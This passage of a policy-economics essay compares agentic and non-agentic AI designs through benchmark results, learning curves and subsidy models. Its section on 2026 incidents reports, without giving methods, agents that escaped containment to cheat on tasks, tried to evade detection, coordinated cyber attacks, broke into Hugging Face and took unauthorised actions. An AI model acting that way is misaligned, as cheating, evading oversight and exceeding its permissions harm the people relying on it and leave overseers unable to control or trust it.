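| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 57.6% | 44.6% |
| Kimi-Dev | 60.4% | 48.6% |
| Kimi K2 | 51.8% | 65.8% |

Kimi K2 is the only one of the four that its developer, Moonshot, had trained heavily as a general agent, and the only one that did better as an agent than in a pipeline. Its pipeline score comes from LLM Stats' *SWE-bench Verified (Agentless)*. DeepSeek's V3.1 shows the same shift, solving 66.0% as an agent compared with 45.4% for an earlier V3 model. The Decoder's *Deepseek's first hybrid model V3.1 outperforms its R1 reasoning model on benchmarks* reports that the architecture hadn't changed. So pipelines seem to have fallen behind after developers began training models to act, as we would expect if much of the agents' lead comes from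 accumulated investment.

These scores are hard to compare directly because the pipelines in the first three rows chose among 40 candidates, while the agents had a single attempt. With one candidate and one test, Kimi-Dev's pipeline score drops to 48.0%, about the same as its score as an agent. Kimi K2's pipeline score appears to come from a single candidate. If 40 candidates helped it as much as they helped Kimi-Dev, it would score about 64%, nearly level with its score as an agent. The table is therefore better evidence that training raised agents' scores than that pipelines are now far behind agents on the same model.

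Developers may also have shifted their training to agents because they saw that agents had more potential. Yang and colleagues found that Kimi-Dev solved 74.0% of the problems at least once in ten attempts as an agent, but needed 30 attempts to reach 73.8% in the pipeline. That fits an intrinsic advantage, because most of its specialised training had been for the pipeline. However, the 150 billion tokens of that training included examples of agents' behaviour, repeated four times, so the model wasn't new to working as an agent.

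Pipelines remain competitive in other work. Kumar, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems*, compared three ways of using DeepSeek-V3.1 on 19 tasks in fields such as finance, health and planning:

| Method | Average score | Cost per 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed pipeline | 0.64 | $0.70 |
| Agent with the same tools | 0.56 | $1.66 |
| Single answer without tools | 0.47 | $0.44 |

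The pipeline beat the agent on 12 of the 19 tasks, even though DeepSeek had trained this model to act. Results again varied widely by kind of task. In a simulated medical-records system, which requires action, the pipeline scored 0.87, the agent 0.69 and the single answer zero. On questions about a small table of penguins, the single answer scored 0.93, higher than both the pipeline and the agent. Better instructions raised the average for single answers to 0.56, level with the agent.

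The main confounder here is engineering time. About nine people spent some six weeks building and adjusting the pipelines, while the agent used their tools with a standard prompt. Agents also avoid the expense of that work. If designing a pipeline for one kind of task costs $5,000, and the pipeline saves $0.96 per 100 tasks, a company would have to run it about 520,000 times to recover the money from lower running costs alone. Agents therefore have an intrinsic advantage in rare or unpredictable jobs, but the case for one in routine jobs is much weaker. Kumar and colleagues add that companies usually run fixed pipelines, citing a survey of systems in use.

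Small differences in any of these comparisons may be noise. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) examined 35 cases on seven benchmarks in which a more expensive agent scored higher than the next cheaper one worth considering. In 27 of them, the difference in accuracy was too small to distinguish from chance.

Pipelines are also an imperfect stand-in for non-agentic designs. They show how a model performs when it can't choose its next step, but the model may still have goals. Kimi-Dev learned to fix bugs through rewards for success, so it could be goal-directed even though its pipeline lets it make few choices.

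### People directing the work

A third kind of study includes the user, whom the first two methods leave out. It compares autonomous work with work under human direction on the same tasks, and in some cases with the same model.

*HAS-Bench* (2026) varied the amount of human control while GPT-4.1 worked on coding and research tasks. Average results improved at each of the three levels tested. Moving from the middle level to the highest turned 27 failures into successes and 13 successes into failures. If the change had made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about 4% of the time. Nearly all of the benefit came from coding, where 19 tasks changed to success and 6 to failure. In research, 8 changed to success and 7 to failure, which is no clear gain.

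In *Workspace-Bench 1.0* (2026), 20 experts did office tasks and could use agents as assistants. They met significantly more of the grading criteria than agents working alone, at every level of difficulty. But the experts brought their own knowledge and could have done much of the work themselves. To measure what the AI contributed, the study would need a group of experts working without it. It would also have to count the experts' time, because an agent that works unsupervised may still be more useful even if its work is slightly worse.

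*Human Tool* (2026) offers contrary evidence. It tested a design in which the AI leads the work and asks people for their judgement when needed. On a creative task, the average quality score was 68.4, compared with 58.6 in the comparison condition, and participants also found the system easier to use. Interviews suggested that they benefited from leaving the planning and coordination to the AI. People can therefore add value without being in charge, and a design that leaves every decision to them may waste their time.

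The same confounder applies here, because the AI in these studies was a model trained to follow instructions or complete tasks. No participants used a system trained from the start to give people good advice. Human direction might add more with such a system, or less if the system were worse at routine steps.

### Improvement for each unit of investment

The most direct way to estimate b is to compare how quickly two designs improve as investment rises. This requires results at several levels of investment, which developers rarely publish.

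Kimi-Dev reports that its pipeline's score rose from 48.0% to 60.4% when it generated 40 candidate changes and 40 tests per problem instead of one of each. That is about 7.7 points for each tenfold increase, but it measures the effect of using more compute on each problem, not of developing a better system. The paper also reports that the pipeline improved steadily as training data increased from 50 billion to 150 billion tokens.

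They trained the original base model and a version with full pipeline training on increasing amounts of data from agents' work. The pipeline-trained version needed only about 8 million tokens to match the best single-attempt score that the base model reached with about 400 million. The earlier investment in pipeline training had cut the amount of agent data needed by a factor of 48. A researcher who counted only the agent data would therefore greatly overestimate how efficiently agents learn.

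A proper test would be to train each design from the same base at several budgets. Suppose a non-agentic system scored 20 after $1 million, 35 after $10 million and 50 after $100 million. Its b would be 15, and extending the line would give 80 at $10 billion. If the true b were 12, the system would reach only 74. The forecast would be too high by much more if progress levelled off, as it must eventually on any benchmark with a maximum score.

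The historical record is poor evidence here, because someone who starts on a non-agentic design today gets a much better base model than the first agent developers had and can copy methods that others paid to discover. The new design may therefore improve faster per dollar than agents did at the same stage, even if it is no better. Adjusting for this would require developers to disclose what they spent and when. DeepSeek, for example, hasn't disclosed how much it spent on making V3.1 a better agent.

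### The experiment that would come closest

A fair experiment would start with a foundation model that nobody has trained on agents' records or rewarded for completing tasks. Several pairs of engineering teams would receive copies. In each pair, one team would build an agent and the other a non-agentic system for the same users. Both teams would get the same computing power, budget for data and number of working hours. Assigning engineers at random would help prevent one design from getting the better people, and using several pairs would show how much of the difference came from the teams.

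Teams with equal budgets should be free to buy different data. The agents' team might buy RL environments, and the other team might buy measurements and checked forecasts. Earlier customers have already paid for environment suppliers to develop their methods, but the first supplier of forecasting data would have to include that cost in its price. The organisers could allow for this by counting the full cost of developing what each team buys as part of that team's spending.

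Professionals should then test the finished systems on real work. They would complete some tasks with the agent, some with the non-agentic system and some without AI, in random order and after enough practice with each. Judges would grade the results without knowing which system, if any, was used. The organisers would record hours worked, running costs and serious mistakes. They would report tasks that require action separately from those that require only an answer.

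They should also measure the time saved instead of asking people about it. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) cites a field trial in which coding assistants slowed down experienced programmers who thought the assistants had made them faster. Testing the systems without human users wouldn't be enough either. *Kolab* (2026) notes that strong autonomous performance may not translate into effective work with people.

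If people succeeded on 60% of tasks with one system and 50% with the other, the last stage would need about 390 tasks per system to detect the difference reliably, assuming independent results. Building the systems would cost far more than testing them.

Repeating the experiment at two budgets, such as $1 million and $10 million per team, would give a first estimate of b for each design. If the agents' lead narrowed at the larger budget, it would be wrong to treat their lead at $1 million as permanent.

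Even with equal budgets, agents would keep part of their accumulated advantage, because engineers have had years of practice building them and many published methods to learn from. The organisers could estimate the size of this remaining advantage by having the same teams build a second version a year later. If the non-agentic systems caught up as their teams gained experience, some of the original gap came from a lack of know-how. If the gap stayed the same, it is more likely to be intrinsic.

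## What would it take for non-agentic designs to catch up?

The investment a non-agentic design would need to overcome agents' accumulated advantage depends on how fast each design improves with experience and whether agents keep improving in the meantime.

### Learning curves

In 1936 the aerospace engineer Theodore Wright published a rule about the cost of aeroplanes, which Our World in Data's *Learning curves* explains. Each time the total number built doubles, the cost falls by the same percentage. Wright's law is

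C(n) = C1 · n^(−b)

where C1 is the cost of the first unit, C(n) is the cost of the nth, and b determines how fast the cost falls. If b is 0.32, each doubling multiplies the cost by 2^(−0.32), or 0.8, which is a 20% fall.

Suppose a useful result costs four times as much from a non-agentic design as from an agent, and each doubling of experience with a design cuts its cost by 20%. If the cost of agents stays fixed, the non-agentic design must double its experience about 6.2 times to catch up, because 0.8^6.2 is about a quarter. It would then have about 74 times its present experience. If both designs double their experience at the same rate, the non-agentic design will remain four times as expensive. If agents take a year to double their experience and the non-agentic design takes six months, it gains one doubling a year on agents and catches up after about 6.2 years.

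But a latecomer needs little new experience to double its total, because it starts with so little. Suppose that both designs have the same C1 and b, and the whole gap comes from agents having 74 units of experience to the rival's one. If each then gains 10 units a year, they will have 174 and 101 after ten years, and the rival will cost only about 19% more. If the gap is instead intrinsic, with the rival's C1 four times as high, equal experience leaves the rival four times as expensive, and it can match agents' cost only with 74 times their experience.

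Experience is harder to measure for AI than for aeroplanes. If spending is a fair measure, 74 times the experience of a design that has had US$250 million (roughly LawZero's total funding) would correspond to about $18.5 billion. OpenAI's projected 2026 spending on computing for research and development was about the same. Shared foundation models would reduce the cost. Nobody seems to have measured a learning rate for either design, so the 20% rate is only an example.

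### Solar power as a precedent

The 20% figure comes from solar panels, the most encouraging precedent for a technology that starts far behind. Between 1976 and 2019, their price fell from $106 to $0.38 per watt while total installed capacity doubled almost 21 times. According to Our World in Data, lower prices made panels worth buying for new purposes, and the extra production lowered prices again. Experts can also be far too pessimistic about a lagging technology. Volts' *Learning curves will lead to extremely cheap clean energy* notes that the models behind major international energy forecasts overestimated the future cost of clean technologies for decades.

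But it is hard to tell whether sales reduce prices or lower prices increase sales. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2022), in *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?*, largely avoided this problem by studying military production in the Second World War, when demand depended on the war and not on prices. They found that production experience and outside technological progress contributed roughly equally. If experience accounted for only half of solar's progress, each subsidized doubling of experience would cut the cost by about 11%, and closing a fourfold gap would take about 5,500 times the experience.

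Solar panels also had rivals that improved more slowly than agents do. Slides from the University of Oxford (2021) describe the cost trend for oil, coal and gas as flat over about 100 years, whereas developers release better agents every few months. A household gets the same electricity from a solar panel as from a coal plant, at least while the sun shines, but someone who replaces an agent with a tool has to do some of the work themselves. Engineers can also learn from each batch of panels they make. AI developers can copy a finished model almost for free, but they learn nothing from making more copies, so their experience has to come from research or from records of how people use the model.

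Spending doesn't guarantee a learning curve either. Most technologies don't follow Wright's law, according to Our World in Data, which gives bicycles and fridges as examples. According to the University of Oxford slides, the cost of nuclear power stayed flat or rose over about 40 years, despite all the work on reactors. Solar prices did fall, but that took four decades, longer than neural networks took to recover.

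### When would a temporary subsidy be enough?

A subsidy is much cheaper if researchers stay with the new technology after it ends. *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, 2012) works out when researchers would stay, in the case of clean and dirty energy. In each period of the model, every scientist chooses whether to work on clean or dirty machines. A success improves a machine by a fixed percentage, so it adds more in absolute terms to the technology that is already more advanced.

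Scientists go where they expect more profit. The expected profit from clean research, divided by that from dirty research, is

(ηc/ηd) × (pc/pd)^(1/(1−α)) × (Lc/Ld) × (Ac/Ad)

The subscript c stands for clean and d for dirty. η is the chance that a project succeeds, p is the price of each kind of energy, L is the number of workers in each sector, and A is the quality each sector's machines have reached. α measures how heavily production relies on machines. The price term favours the less advanced technology, because its output is scarcer and therefore more expensive. The last two terms, market size and past progress, both favour the more advanced one when the two kinds of energy can replace each other.

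The balance between these forces depends on the elasticity of substitution, ε, which measures how readily buyers switch when relative prices change. A 10% fall in the relative price of clean energy raises its use relative to dirty energy by about 37% if ε is 3, and by about 15% if ε is 1.3. Whenever ε is above 1, researchers favour the more advanced technology, and its lead grows.

Suppose α is one third, ε is 3, research has the same chance of success in both sectors, and clean machines are half as good as dirty ones. A subsidy of about 160% of the profits from clean research would then move every scientist into clean research. If clean machines improve by 10% a year while dirty ones do not improve, clean machines overtake dirty ones in about eight years. The government can then end the subsidy, because by then market size and past progress favour clean research.

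Acemoglu and colleagues call the technologies strong substitutes if ε is at least 1/(1−α), which is 1.5 here. A temporary subsidy can then prevent an environmental disaster if it starts early enough. With weak substitutes (ε between 1 and 1.5), a smaller subsidy will redirect research, about 24% if ε is 1.3. But dirty energy use keeps growing afterwards, so only a permanent policy can prevent a disaster. If ε is below 1, the technologies are complements, and more of one increases the need for the other. Research then goes to the backward technology anyway, and a temporary subsidy has no lasting effect on how scientists divide their time.

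There is good evidence that incentives can redirect research. *Directed Technical Change and Environmental Economics*, a review, finds ample evidence that innovation responds to changes such as higher fuel prices. It is harder to assume that a subsidy for non-agentic designs would redirect all AI researchers. A charity or government will more likely hire a small share of them while the rest go on improving agents. If agents improve by 50% a year and a non-agentic design improves by 60%, the non-agentic design will take nearly 11 years to close a twofold gap.

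### Is non-agentic AI a close substitute for agents?

Nobody seems to have estimated ε for agents and non-agentic designs. A company that sold both could estimate it by varying the price of one and counting how many customers switched. Without such an estimate, the best guide to ε is the kind of work involved.

Acemoglu and colleagues expect renewable energy to be a close substitute for fossil fuel if people can store and transport it efficiently, because it does the same job. An alternative that made people permanently use less energy, such as less effective transport, would be a poor substitute. A tool AI that hands the steps of a long job back to its user is more like less effective transport than like renewable energy.

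| Relation to agents | Example | What the model implies |
|---|---|---|
| Strong substitute | Predicting a protein's shape or the chance that a drug works | A temporary subsidy could be enough |
| Weak substitute | Suggesting changes to a programmer who would otherwise delegate the whole job | Research could move for good, but limiting the use of agents would take a permanent policy |
| Complement | A guardrail that checks an agent's actions | Demand for guardrails grows with demand for agents |

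LawZero's planned guardrail belongs in the last row. It could find customers without a long campaign against agents, but it would also make agents easier to sell. People who want safer agents should welcome the guardrail, but those who want fewer agents need a substitute, and a temporary subsidy probably won't produce one good enough for long office jobs.

### Research money

In the model, the best policy combines a carbon tax with a subsidy for clean research. A carbon tax alone would have to be higher and would distort the economy more. The nearest equivalents for AI are liability for harm and funding for alternative designs.

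*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that companies probably do too little exploratory safety research, because its costs are fixed and come at the beginning while much of the benefit goes to others. This is the usual case for public grants. Governments are now spending heavily on AI research, but mostly without choosing between designs:

| Programme | Sum | Predictive work | Work on autonomous systems |
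|---|---|---|---|
| Genesis Mission, United States | Over $5 billion | Models that identify disease risks earlier | Agentic workflows for designing and testing weapons components |
| Sovereign AI, United Kingdom | £500 million | A physics-based model for designing chemicals | Systems that learn by acting, and training for autonomous defence systems |

MeriTalk's *Federal Agencies Commit More Than $5B for Genesis Mission* describes the American projects. Eleven technology companies have pledged another $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits, according to CoinGape's *Anthropic Backs U.S. Genesis Mission With $150 Million to Expand Claude AI*. Anthropic's share includes access to its agent Claude Code, so a scientist who joins to build a predictor may also get used to delegating work to an agent.

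The British fund offers each start-up up to a million GPU hours, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get first backing*. It has invested in Potential Sciences, whose chemistry model could cut the cost of some calculations to a hundredth, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI puts cash and compute behind UK startup*. It has also backed Ineffable Intelligence, which the AlphaGo researcher David Silver founded to build systems that learn from experience, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *UK backs company building breakthrough AI that can discover new knowledge*. In November 2026 it joined a $70 million investment in Agon, which is building a simulated battlefield, so public money is in effect funding an RL environment (Cabinet Office, *Sovereign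 AI and National Security Strategic Investment Fund backing British autonomous defence*). The Canadian and German grant to LawZero is far smaller than the Genesis Mission, but its purpose is to develop Scientist AI.

General AI safety funding doesn't necessarily reach alternative designs either. *Whose Safety?* (2026) found that work on attacking or constraining models rose from 18% of safety papers in 2020 to 60% in 2025, following the spread of chat models. Agent foundations, the most theoretical category, fell from 17.6% to 0.6%. This decline suggests that safety researchers also move toward the systems companies deploy, though agent foundations is not the same as non-agentic AI.

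Funders of non-agentic work could require the kind of comparison with an ordinary model that LawZero plans, which would be more useful evidence than a promising demonstration. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, notes that safer designs can perform worse, and recommends measuring this trade-off on realistic tasks and looking for designs that reduce it.

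### Purchasing and prizes

Government orders would give a non-agentic design paying customers and experience, much as wartime orders did for weapons. They would have little influence on the large agent developers. Federal contracts bring in less than 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue, according to CoinGape, a cryptocurrency news site that cites the company's stock-market disclosures. The blogger Zvi, in *AI #190*, puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, and 1% of that is $168 million, which would be an enormous sum for a small supplier of forecasting systems. A health service could order calibrated forecasts and pay according to their accuracy. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) also mentions the possibility of scoring bids partly on how well the AI complements people.

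A government that offers a prize pays only for success, so it doesn't have to guess which team will win. But the teams have to fund the work themselves first. A $50 million prize is worth $5 million to a team with a 10% chance of winning, which would cover a small experiment but not a model that costs billions. Prizes therefore suit goals that are cheap to pursue and can be checked, such as forecasting better than an ordinary model of the same size. It would be much harder to award a prize for building a model with no hidden goals, because no test can yet show that a model has none.

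### Taxes and liability

Acemoglu has also proposed taxing labour and capital more equally, as *From Firms to Computation* explains. Suppose a job takes someone an hour with a tool AI and costs $65, made up of $50 in wages, $10 in payroll tax and $5 for the AI. An agent that does the same job for $60 is cheaper. Without the payroll tax, using the tool would cost $55 and the agent would be the more expensive option. Some of agents' commercial advantage may therefore come from tax rules unrelated to AI.

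Liability matters more if agents cause more accidents. Suppose a job is worth $100 to a company after costs if an agent does it, and $80 with a tool. The agent causes $10,000 of harm to outsiders once in 200 jobs, an average of $50 per job, and the tool once in 1,000, an average of $10. The company chooses the agent if it doesn't have to pay for the harm, but if it does, the agent is worth only $50 and the tool $70. However, if a guardrail costing $5 per job reduces the agent's accidents to one in 1,000, the agent is worth $85 and is again the better choice. Liability may therefore encourage guardrails more than tools. It also does little to prevent catastrophes, because a company can't pay more than it owns.

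The effects of safety rules depend on their details. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a developer that can charge more for safer AI because its business customers bear some of the cost of failures. In this model, audits and fines increase safety spending but may slow adoption, while subsidies increase safety spending and profits at public expense. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) uses a different model and finds that weak rules can backfire if they apply only to the companies that adapt general-purpose AI to specific uses. It also finds that suitable standards for both those companies and the original developer improve safety and performance.

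### Did the events of 2026 change the incentives?

The agent incidents of 2026 could have made non-agentic designs more attractive by showing customers what agents can do wrong. Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* describes agents that escaped containment to cheat on their tasks, tried to evade detection and coordinated cyber attacks. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

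So far the incidents seem to have increased demand for controls more than for alternatives. Tredger (2026), in *Hugging Face incident charged up interest in agentic AI, say pros*, found that security and technology professionals saw no loss of enthusiasm for agents. Many of them work for companies that sell security products, so they benefit from saying that customers will keep their agents and need protection. A survey reported in ITPro's *AI agents have a mind of their own* has the same weakness because it comes from a security supplier. Half of its more than 380 respondents had confirmed or suspected an unauthorised action by an agent in the past year, yet 86% of their organisations used agents. Only 17.5% could automatically stop an agent that misbehaved.

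Companies that choose agents over tools may be acting sensibly, at least for themselves. In a Harris Poll described in TechRadar's *Over half of UK firms say an AI agent has gone rogue*, 31% of 685 chief information officers said an agent had broken a policy in a way that affected their business or a customer. Suppose agents are worth $1 million a year to a company and tools are worth $700,000. If there is a 31% chance of an incident that costs $500,000, the expected loss is $155,000, so agents are still worth more, at $845,000.

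The training pauses were too short to let a rival catch up. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, and the Associated Press reported another pause in training its latest models in September. A rival that doubles its experience every six months would cut its costs by about 1.7% in two weeks. At that rate, closing a fourfold cost gap would take a pause of just over three years. Zvi wrote in *AI #195* that OpenAI and Anthropic had released GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 by November.

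The rewards for researchers may have shifted even further toward agents. CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* reports that Anthropic's stock-market listing made many of its employees millionaires. That makes similar jobs more attractive to other researchers, though it also means some employees can afford to leave. LawZero, however, won its government grant two months after the Hugging Face attack, and Bengio's statement, quoted by BetaKit, mentioned "recent events". The timing is weak evidence that the incidents led to the grant, because the governments may have been considering it well before the attack.

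### Objections to helping non-agentic designs

Better predictors can also make better agents, because an agent can use a predictor's forecasts and plans directly. Agents might even benefit more than people do. A predictor that improves from slightly below human level to human level adds little to what people can already plan for themselves, but it could add a lot to an agent that planned badly. This objection is weaker now that agents are common, because their developers already have excellent predictors and would gain little from a small non-agentic model. The danger would be greater if Scientist AI succeeded, because agent developers would want to use any method that produced better predictions for the same money.

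Acemoglu and colleagues write that their results can still hold with some spillover between technologies, as long as the clean technology can eventually advance without relying on the dirty one. Non-agentic AI might meet that condition, since foundation models already get most of their knowledge from prediction. Even so, the predictors could still be used to improve agents. Funders could limit this by paying for work that does little to improve agents, such as displays that help people compare options, and by giving approved users access to a model without releasing it.

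Governments may also choose badly. Riddle (2026) reports in *Trump administration launches $5B AI initiative aimed at advancing science* that the American government had ended or frozen thousands of research grants that it said did not match its priorities. One Yale biologist lost a federal grant in January and later won Genesis Mission money for related work, so the new programme's total overstates the additional support for science. Rozen (2026) adds in *Feds commit $5B to AI-powered research for construction* that planned changes to research funding would give the administration more control over how scientists use the money. A government can reduce the damage from a bad choice by starting with small bets. If each of ten designs independently has a 10% chance of working, and $10 million is enough to test one, spending $100 million on all ten gives a 65% chance of finding at least one that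 works, compared with 10% if all the money goes to a single design.

Other countries might keep building agents whatever one government does. In an earlier version of their paper, Acemoglu and colleagues found that environmental regulation in rich countries alone may be enough to avoid a global disaster, but only if clean and dirty energy are close enough substitutes. Tools are probably weak substitutes for agents in long office jobs, so a country acting alone has less reason for optimism there.

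Finally, any policy that slows agents deprives people of useful services in the meantime. Acemoglu and colleagues measure this loss by how long the economy takes, after research switches to clean energy, to grow as much as it otherwise would have in one year. With the values from the earlier example, it takes three years if clean machines are half as good as dirty ones, five if they are a quarter as good, and ten if they are an eighth as good. Postponing the switch while the gap widens therefore makes the slowdown longer. The slowdown occurs because every scientist leaves the more productive technology. Paying for a few hundred more researchers to work on non-agentic designs would deprive users of very little, but agents would keep improving at nearly the same rate.
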